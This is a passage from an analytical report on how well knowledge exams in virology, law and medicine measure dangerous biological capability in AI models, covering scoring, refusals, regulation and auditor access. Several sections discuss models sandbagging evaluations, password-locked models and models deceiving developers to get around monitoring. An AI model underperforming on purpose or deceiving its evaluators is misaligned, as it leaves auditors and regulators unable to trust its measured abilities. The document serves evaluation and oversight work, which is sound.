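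The original questions are multiple choice. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that o3 scored 78% and human experts averaged 79%, apparently on that version. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. It gave the new questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and calculated that the 80th-percentile scientist scored 54%. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than o3, scored 41.4% on them.

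The answer options seem to account for most of the difference. Choosing the right fix from a list is easier than thinking of it, for scientists as well as models. A model helping to troubleshoot experiments in a real laboratory would have no list, so the short-answer score is probably a better guide to its usefulness, even though written answers allow grading errors.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced the collection with *LABBench2* because models had neared perfect scores on parts of it or had outscored people. They say they used multiple choice in the original to make marking easier. The new version of ProtocolQA has 125 questions based on longer procedures, some of them unpublished, and the model must identify the error itself. The prompt also limits the model to naming one error, because models tend to suggest several changes and might otherwise list enough to include the right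 one. On the task types that both collections cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one.

### Scores in 2026

The most recent scores come from reports by OpenAI and Reflection. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra for OpenAI, whose report also includes some results for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and 12 other open models.

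| Exam | Expert reference | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-V2 | 21.1% | 57.7% | not given | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% |
| HPCT | 31% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0% |
| WCB | 14% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |

The figures for OpenAI's models exclude questions the model refused to answer, while Reflection's count refusals as wrong answers. Reflection's models worked without tools such as web search, and on VCT-V2 they answered only the 107 questions that don't need an image. The expert reference in that row is for the same 107 questions. Reflection's VCT scores therefore don't measure the ability to read images, which the other 172 questions require and SecureBio considers an important part of troubleshooting.

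Reflection also had to correct a formatting problem. In the prompt, the placeholder showing models where to put their answer began with a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign into their replies. The marking software would have treated these clear answers as missing, so Reflection removed the dollar signs before marking. Otherwise, the scores would have understated those models' abilities.

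All of these scores are high compared with the human baselines. The weakest of the 13 open models scored 48.3% on HPCT, while the experts scored 31%. Anyone can download open models, so the skills these exams measure are no longer confined to models that a company can monitor or withdraw.

Developers have to decide what score should count as worrying. For the VCT, OpenAI uses 31%, an estimate of how well the 80th-percentile virologist would do. AI Frontiers objects to thresholds this high because an average virologist, who has more than enough skill to be dangerous, would score about 22% and raise no concern. This is a good argument if the test is meant to show whether a model could replace an expert, since most experts would also score below the threshold.

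### Refusals

OpenAI also ran the original VCT itself, along with three other exams meant to show whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. One is the short-answer ProtocolQA. Another, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 four-option questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. The third, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 short-answer questions based on procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratories and then deliberately added errors to.

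Astra refused more questions on some of these exams than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right, while SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scoring. The middle column below, calculated from OpenAI's two figures, shows what SecureBio's method would give for the same answers.

| OpenAI's exam | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
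|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge exam, Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. This puts it below the 80% threshold if refusals count as wrong, and above it under either of the other scoring methods.

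Counting refusals as wrong answers confuses unwillingness with inability. Counting them as right gives an upper bound on the exam score, as OpenAI intends, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI warns that some of the large rises in its adjusted scores come mostly from safety training that made Astra refuse more, not from a gain in ability.

Leaving refusals out of the score changes the exam, because a model probably refuses the questions that sound most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on HPCT and on a companion exam in molecular biology, but scored better than other models on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 90 of HPCT's 100 questions, its score depends on ten answers and has a margin of error of up to 31 percentage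 points either way.

Reflection recorded refusals on WCB but not on the VCT or HPCT. On WCB, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and excluding those questions raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. Beam's scores on the two virology exams may therefore be slightly too low. This matters more for an open model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, one with little or no training to refuse. OpenAI did this for its exams on more advanced biological design. The virology scores above come from versions that could refuse.

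### Which exams still separate strong models

In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team calls many biology evaluations "pretty much saturated". An exam is saturated when strong models score so similarly that it can no longer rank them. Models can beat human experts on an exam without saturating it, because their scores may still differ widely from one another.

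WMDP reached this point first. OpenAI thinks its tacit knowledge exam may have reached it too and that TroubleshootingBench may be close. It is considering retiring both exams.

HPCT also looks close to saturation, although the best scores are only around two-thirds. Beam came first among the open models, but four others were within one percentage point of it, and the margin of error on 100 questions is almost ten points either way. Reflection ran each model three times, which evens out variation between runs but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. Another reason to doubt Beam's first place is that it came eighth of 13 on WCB and eighth again on SecureBio's exam in general molecular biology. The two OpenAI models score about five points higher than Beam, and part of that gap may come from the different treatment of refusals.

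The VCT shows the same bunching. Astra is far ahead of the open models on general tests of ability, yet it scores about the same as GLM-5.2, an open model, on VCT-V2. The comparison is loose because GLM-5.2 answered only the text questions, but strong models may be nearing the highest score the exam allows. Under all-or-nothing marking, a few mistakes in the answer key can greatly lower that score. If each question had seven statements and the key were wrong on about 7% of them, a virologist who judged every statement correctly would score only 60%. Nothing shows that the VCT's key has that many errors, but a score of 58% might be closer to the maximum than it appears.

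WCB still separates models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 20 points more than the best open model, and Kimi K3 scored ten points more than Beam. The first gap exceeds the margin of error of about 14 points for comparing two scores on 96 questions, although the true margin is wider because the questions come in related groups. Refusals can't explain much of it, since only one of the 13 open models refused more often than Beam, but different markers might explain some of it. Models can also still improve on the short-answer ProtocolQA and the harder tasks in LABBench2.

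Astra's ProtocolQA score does not clearly fall below the 54% threshold. The score is at most 45.4%, with every refusal counted as correct, but the margin of error on 108 questions is about nine points, enough to reach the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists' scores and so depends on the best four or so.

A saturated exam can still help an auditor who suspects sandbagging. If 13 open models all score between 48% and 61% on HPCT, a new model of similar general ability that scored 15% would stand out. The auditor would then have good reason to ask its developer for an explanation, which might be innocent. For example, the developer might have removed hazardous biology from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

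## What do bar and medical licensing exams tell an auditor?

An auditor needs a measure of a model's ability from outside virology to judge whether a low virology score is odd for that model. The 2023 commenter proposed the bar exam and a medical licensing exam as such measures. Both have an official pass mark, though neither tests hazardous knowledge. Thousands of people take them, so an auditor can compare a model with a much larger human sample than the 19 scientists behind OpenAI's ProtocolQA threshold.

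### GPT-4 and the top 10%

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated one. The figure does match a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez worked out where the same score would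 fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

To estimate the last two rows, Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution. GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, which is a pass at least where the pass mark is 270. An auditor who quotes a percentile should therefore say which group it refers to and give the score and the pass mark. Pass marks also vary, because each state or territory sets its own (NCBE, 2026). NCBE began replacing the exam with a new one in July 2026 and will hold the old one for the last time in February 2028, after which the old exam's human comparison data will slowly go out of date.

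Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the bar exam again and it scored 75.6%, almost the same as the original 75.7%. He had less confidence in the score for the written half. The original graders were lawyers, but they had no training in marking bar exams and didn't report using an official rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with examples of good answers from Maryland, but the marks those examples had received were unpublished.

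He also found that GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt said that this was a bar exam and included worked examples. Among candidates who passed, this difference would move GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this half of the exam. An auditor who used only the plain prompt would have missed some of GPT-4's knowledge of law, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

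### Scores in 2026

Leading models now answer nearly all of the multiple-choice bar questions correctly. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report by Thomson Reuters on its own models, tested 12 models on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 93.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored lowest at 77.3%. That is slightly higher than GPT-4's score in 2023, although the two studies may not have used the same questions. Thomson Reuters has an interest in how its own models compare, but the three top-scoring models are from other companies.

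Results on medical exams are similar. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on several sets of medical questions, including 1,273 from MedQA, a public collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The pass mark is 60%, and human experts score 87%. Every model passed, with scores from 67.5% to 94.7%, and the top four were too close to rank. On Japan's national medical exam, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four leading models of 2025, again with no significant differences.

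These exams can still separate weak models from strong ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. On MedQA, the six larger models scored within six points of one another, while the smaller ones ranged from 67.5% to 94.0%. All 12 models answered the same 668 questions correctly and missed the same 12, so only the remaining 593, a little under half, distinguished the models.

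Models do worse, or at least improve more slowly, when they have to write their answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready? (2025)* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the highest-scoring human candidates on Indian law exams. The model beat them on all four objective exams, by 14 to 25 points on three of them, but on three written papers all five graders gave the human answers a higher total, by 9 to 50 marks. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that University of Maryland law professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from B to A+. A year later, the newer GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better, though a model that already gets some A+ grades has limited room to improve.

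### What a pass means

A person who passes a licensing exam has usually spent years in law school or medical school, and the pass mark was chosen with such people in mind. A model may reach the same score by recognising the right answer among the options without being able to produce it, or by remembering the question from its training data. Martínez points out that people take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 has absorbed so much text that it in effect takes the exam with the books open.

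Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on seeing a familiar right answer. They replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

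The planet question from earlier would become "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?" with the options (A) Venus, (B) None of the other answers, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. Someone who knows the answer is Mercury will choose B, but someone who would only have recognised Mercury on seeing it may well choose Venus.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, a loss of 8.8 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 55 to 29, a loss of 38.2 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on matching familiar patterns, because both versions require the same medical reasoning.

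That last point is debatable. In the original version, a model can choose the best option even if it isn't sure about the others, while in the altered version it has to be confident enough to reject all three. Doctors might also score lower on the altered version, but the study didn't test any. The study was also small, and its models date from early 2025 or before. However, the two reasoning models' scores fell the least, which suggests the weakness may shrink as models improve.

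Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer options. The models answered 2,576 medical questions in their own words, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. All 12 models in this part of the study lost about 24 points or more. The two that lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points, were Google's MedGemma models, which had special training in medicine. The gap between larger and smaller models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the written version also separates models better.

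Part of the fall probably comes from questions that don't work without their options, rather than from what the models know. For example, one dentistry question asks for "the true statement" about a molar, which nobody could answer reliably without seeing the statements. O'Brien and colleagues dropped about 15% of the WMDP biology questions for this sort of reason when they removed the options. If the same share of the medical questions were unanswerable, they could account for up to 13 of the 31 points. The grading seems to be a smaller problem. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts agreed with 49 and did not reject the other.

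The same study tested for memorised questions by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the original question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model 9.3%. These figures don't prove memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out the question from unusual options. On average the models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others, which is close to their overall score. Memorised questions therefore don't seem to explain most of a passing score, unless a model can remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

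A pass on these exams shows that the model has broad knowledge of the subject and can handle multiple-choice questions, but it is poor evidence that the model could do a doctor's or lawyer's work. In Chen and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the bar questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, but Haiku did better on a benchmark of longer legal tasks that models carry out as agents, with 60.5% to Gemini's 55.5%.

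### Licensing exams as a control

The weaker claim is enough to justify using the licensing exams as a control in a hazard audit. The exams measure how the model does on similar questions when nobody has a motive to make it fail. A developer that wants to hide its model's knowledge of dangerous biology has little reason to hide knowledge of contract law or heart disease, which customers may be paying for.

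Some licensing bodies already check for uneven results. In 2022 and 2023, Korea's medical exam required at least 60% overall and 40% in each part, so a candidate couldn't make up for a very weak part with strong ones. *KorMedMCQA-V (2026)* applied these rules to models that can read images. All five proprietary models passed both years' exams, but only one of nine models built for medicine passed the 2022 exam.

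Suppose an auditor gives a new model three exams, all with four options and marked in the same way, and compares it with eight other models of similar general ability. The scores here are invented:

| Exam | New model | Eight comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 90% | 86–94% |
| Medical licensing exam | 91% | 87–94% |
| Basic virology | 41% | 80–89% |

The correction for guessing suggests that the new model knows about 88% of the medical answers but only 21% of the virology answers. With 200 virology questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so bad luck can't explain the difference. General weakness can't explain it either, because the model does as well as its peers in law and medicine. This reasoning holds only if the virology exam is basic, because many models that pass medical exams might do badly on specialist laboratory questions, and that would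 need no special explanation.

The auditor should look at several innocent explanations before suspecting anyone:

- **Filtered training data.** The developer may have filtered the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or used unlearning afterwards. It should be able to describe what it did, and the auditor would expect the model to be weak on the same topics however the questions are worded.
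- **Refusals.** The model may be declining to answer questions about viruses. The auditor can count the refusals or ask for a helpful-only version.
- **Format.** The virology exam may use a layout or marking method that the model handles badly. Running all three exams again with a different method would show whether the gap depends on it.
- **A control score that is too high.** The licensing questions are public, so the model may have memorised some of them. The developer may also have trained it specially in law or medicine. Chen and colleagues' additional training, which concentrated on professional work such as law, raised an open model's bar score from 86.8% to 90.8%. Newly written control questions would help with memorisation, and the auditor can ask about special training.

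The suspicious explanation is sandbagging. The auditor can't use the control to tell sandbagging from filtering, since in both cases the model does well in law and medicine and badly in virology, but the gap is a good reason to ask for access to the weights.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance (2025)* sorts medical questions into 11 topics from the US licensing exam and estimates a model's ability in each. It uses a simpler form of item response theory than Land and Bikel did, without parameters for guessing or faulty answer keys. The estimates account for each question's difficulty, so a low result in one topic is less likely to be due only to harder questions. An auditor could add basic virology as a twelfth topic and check whether the model is much weaker there than in the most closely related medical topics.

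This kind of check would miss small deficits. If a lock lowered the new model's virology score from 88% to 80%, the score would still be within the range of its peers. A developer that expected the comparison could also make the model fail some of the medical questions, so that its scores looked evenly mediocre. That would be harder to keep up in public, because customers and independent testers could run the same licensing exams on the version the company sells.

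## How much of what regulators want to know can an exam measure?

An auditor could correct every distortion in an exam score and still not know whether the model is dangerous in the way regulators care about. Four legal texts now deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable models: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. They mostly concern what people could do with a model's help, and under them developers decide what exam score, if any, should cause alarm.

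### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce any serious risks. The Code is a voluntary way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

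The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The first includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

The Code requires companies to choose evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk, and to include some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. Its examples of methods include "Q&A sets", "benchmarks", "human uplift studies" and "proxy evaluations for classified materials". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A known-answer exam is therefore an accepted method, but a company can't assume it is enough. The Code doesn't require studies with human participants.

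It is stricter about elicitation. Evaluators must use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". They must at least match what a relevant attacker could do to draw out the model's abilities, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested techniques. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model, running a virology exam once with a plain prompt wouldn't meet this standard.

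Allowing more attempts is another way to elicit ability, but it doesn't suit every exam. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with the Code, mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This makes sense for a long written task that a user could retry. But on a four-option exam, a model guessing at random five times per question would get about 76% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75⁵).

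Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report with its results, its marking and elicitation methods, and a comparison with human scores where one exists. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are too few to check an answer key, because if 5% of its answers were wrong, a sample of five questions would include at least one of those errors only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

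Exam scores have their most direct legal effect in the Code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can skip outside evaluation of a new model if that model is no riskier than a suitable reference model, such as one that has already had the full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.

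Most specialist exams are too short to reveal small differences between two models. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. On a 100-question exam such as HPCT, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about six points. Reducing that to two points would take about 960 questions. The biology part of WMDP is long enough, but leading models already score too high on it for the comparison to mean much.

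The rule also rewards a low score. A password-locked model could meet the benchmark condition. But a company that had built the lock would violate another condition, which requires the company to know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. If a model sandbagged on its own, its developer might believe in good faith that both conditions were met.

### The state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covers models that escape human control, and models that carry out cyberattacks or certain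 serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. According to the WMDP paper, its questions on building a biological agent mostly cover easily found information, so a high score on them mostly shows knowledge that the law excludes. The VCT fits the law better because SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts had answered using web search. A developer's lawyer could still argue that some of the answers are in published papers and that the non-experts failed to find them.

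SB 53's main duties fall on companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and uses third parties. It must also publish a summary of the results for every new model. Each company decides what its tests contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. To address opponents' concerns, legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

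The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and the same exclusion. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules.

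Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it also leaves the thresholds to developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the most significant difference as a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor could presumably confirm, without testing the model, that a company had run the exams it promised in its framework.

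All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith. A company that locked its model and then published the low score as evidence of safety would probably break this rule. A company that reported a low score without realising its model was sandbagging probably wouldn't, if it had tested the model with reasonable care.

If a model deliberately fails an exam, its developer might also have to report it. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. A virology exam isn't designed to provoke deception, so deliberately failing one could qualify, but the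 company would have to discover the deception first.

### Developers' own thresholds

The laws leave thresholds to developers, so the companies' definitions matter a great deal. OpenAI's "High" level in biology applies to a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. Its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. All three thresholds describe help to a person, and none is defined by an exam score.

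Exam scores are evidence about whether a model has reached such a level. OpenAI compares them with reference scores, but GPT-6 Astra scored well above the reference score for the VCT and below the one for short-answer ProtocolQA. So someone at the company has to decide what the combination means.

xAI seems to come closest to using scores as a rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes its releases as "gated by benchmark-linked thresholds", but adds that its framework doesn't explicitly define how the company reaches decisions about deployment. A threshold of this kind needn't involve a knowledge exam, either. It could limit how often a model complies with dangerous requests, which is a test of its safeguards.

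A fixed threshold score would be easy for outsiders to check and hard for a company to explain away. But the result would depend heavily on details of marking, such as how the company counts refusals, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Exams also saturate as models improve. For biological risk, the Code requires companies to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and a saturated exam can't provide that unreached level. The alternative to a fixed score is to let each company set its own threshold and judge whether its model has crossed it.

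### What the exams cover

The table compares seven things a regulator might want to know about a model with what a known-answer exam can measure.

| Property | Exam measures it | Reason | A closer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Directly | The model either knows the keyed fact or doesn't, although exam writers leave out the most dangerous facts | A restricted exam on sensitive material |
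| Troubleshooting | By proxy | The question's author has already picked out the relevant details of the problem | Helping someone with a real failed experiment |
| Planning | By proxy | A question can test one decision, but a long plan rarely has a single right answer | Long tasks that experts mark |
| Tool use | By proxy | A key can check the result if the model needs a tool to find the answer | Tasks in which the model operates software |
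| Hands-on skill | Not at all | The model answers in text, and a person has to do the work | A laboratory study with and without the model |
| Willingness to help | By proxy | Auditors can count refusals, but few attackers would phrase a request as an exam question | Realistic requests for help |
| Strength of safeguards | Not at all | Nobody taking or marking the exam is trying to break them | Experts trying to get past them |

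How much the missing rows matter depends on whom the regulator is worried about. Novices usually lack hands-on skill, so they may still be unable to do the work even if a model gives them all the facts. A trained biologist already has that skill, so most of what a model can add may be specialist knowledge from outside their field, which is close to what exams such as HPCT and WCB measure. An exam might therefore be more useful for judging the risk from experts than the risk from novices, even though OpenAI uses its exams to help judge the risk from novices.

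The 2023 commenter had good reason to claim that tests with known answers "capture much of the concerning behavior", because hazardous capabilities require knowledge. A model that knows nothing about virology can't give expert-level help with a virus, even if it is willing to help and its safeguards are weak. A regulator who could be confident that a model lacked such knowledge could skip the slower and more expensive tests.

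Exams also make it easy to compare models. An auditor can give the same questions to every model, or to one model at several points in its training to see how its ability changes. The Code calls for lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's development. A study with human participants takes too long to repeat every few weeks, and a different group of participants could give a different result for the same model.

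Two things weaken the argument from necessity. A low score doesn't prove ignorance unless the auditor has elicited the model's full ability. A model with web search can also look up facts it doesn't know, so an exam taken without tools could underestimate what the product people use can do. The Code requires evaluators to match the tools and software that users are likely to have.

One argument that exams measure little of what regulators want to know is that the laws concern real-world outcomes, while an exam tests isolated steps towards them. Suppose a project involves ten difficult problems in a row, and a model solves each one correctly 58% of the time, roughly Astra's score on the VCT. If any mistake would go unnoticed and ruin the project, the chance of success would be 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. In practice, a failed experiment is often obvious and the person can ask again, so the real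 chance could be far higher, but it can't be calculated from the exam score.

Exam writers also leave out the most dangerous material, so a score is evidence about the hazard only if models that know the material on the exam also tend to know what was left out. This is likely for a model trained on ordinary data, but less likely if the developer removed only the sensitive documents from the training data.

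Exams also don't measure safeguards. Two companies could release the same model, one with filters that block dangerous requests and one without. Tested without the filters, the model would get the same exam score in both cases, but the risk to the public would differ greatly. The Code therefore requires companies to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model when evaluators have fully elicited its abilities. An exam can help estimate only the second of these risks.

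The commenter's claim was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. The main uncertainty then was whether models knew enough to be dangerous, which exams can measure well. Leading models now outscore experts on the hardest virology exams, so most open questions concern the parts of the table that exams cover badly or not at all. Exams remain useful for models that score low, because the auditor then has to find out whether the low score is real.

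### What each level of access allows

What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them do. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes closed models, which people can use only through interfaces the developer controls, from open models, whose weights anyone can download. An auditor of an open model already has all the access described below, except information about how the developer trained it.

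An auditor with an ordinary interface can send questions and read the answers, which is enough to run an exam, try different prompts and compare scores in virology with those in law or medicine. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, so the auditor can mark the model by the probability it assigns to each answer letter. The auditor still can't compute gradients, and every question passes through the developer's computers.

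A fine-tuning interface lets the auditor upload training examples. The developer then trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the auditor can question that copy. The auditor therefore doesn't need to see the weights to run the fine-tuning test that Roger recommended in 2023. But the auditor has to trust that the developer carried out the training as requested. The developer may also screen uploads for hazardous content, and could reject the questions the auditor needs to use.

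An auditor who has the weights can choose any training method, compute gradients for the prompt as well as for the weights, and examine the model's internal activity. The exam can also stay secret, because the auditor runs it on separate computers. But every additional copy of the weights is another that somebody could steal. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and return gradients and other internal values on request. The auditor can then run a gradient search, but has to trust that the values are genuine.

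Roger argued in 2023 that ordinary interface access is not enough when the developer is dishonest, even if the company's own staff use the same interface as the auditor, because they could type a password that the auditor doesn't know. An honest developer could make an ordinary interface much more useful by offering a helpful-only version of the model and sharing the prompts that work best. But dishonest developers will also claim to be honest, which makes it hard for the auditor to tell the two apart.

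### What access the rules and promises give

The EU rules go furthest towards meeting Roger's objection:

| Rule | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Code, full assessment | The company's evaluators and qualified outside evaluators | Adequate access, including gradients, internal activity and raw outputs "as appropriate", and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Code, after release | An adequate number of outside evaluators | Free access to the most capable released version and its least restricted counterpart, possibly only through an API |
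| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and independent experts | Access on request, through an API or other technical means, including source code |
| California and New York laws | Nobody in particular | A published description of how the company uses third parties |
| Illinois law | The compliance auditor | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |

The Code is the only one of these that mentions gradients. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it prohibits companies from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, which would help keep private exams private. However, the phrase "as appropriate" lets a company argue that its evaluators don't need gradients. A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones but finds none, or if its model counts as similarly safe.

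Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either when the company's documents are insufficient to show compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The article doesn't mention weights or gradients, but its phrase "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them. This power matters most when a company is uncooperative, because the Code binds only companies that sign it.

Illinois protects the auditor's independence better than the auditor's access. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. Access to "reasonably necessary" materials might include the model's weights if the audit had to check whether a reported exam score was accurate. If the audit only had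 to check whether the company followed its own procedures, documents would probably be enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could use the weights without taking a copy away, which would avoid much of the security problem. They could also ask staff how the company trained the model and whether it had removed any biology from the data. But if their agreements gave them only the ordinary interface, they would be no better placed to find a password than a remote auditor.

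## Does a high exam score mean a model would help someone in a laboratory?

Leading models now outscore expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. For that ability to lead to harm, four things have to happen:

1. The model knows what the person needs to know.
2. The person asks in a way that brings the knowledge out.
3. The person understands the answer and notices if it is wrong.
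4. The work succeeds in the laboratory.

An exam tests only whether the model can answer a question correctly. It doesn't test whether a person would know what to ask, understand the answer, or be able to act on it, because whoever writes the exam supplies the questions and nobody has to use the answers. Testing those three steps requires an uplift trial, which compares people who can use a model with people who have only the internet.

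### Trials at a computer

The ten non-scientists in the study by Zhang and colleagues also answered some questions with help from leading 2025 models. Their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on HPCT, exceeding the experts' score on both.

Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on longer tasks such as coding. Across all the tasks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

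The novices often did worse than the models they used. On SecureBio's molecular biology exam, a model working alone scored 49.2%, about twice the 25.3% that novices with models scored. The novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers, but a novice has no easy way of knowing which model is best, and about half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

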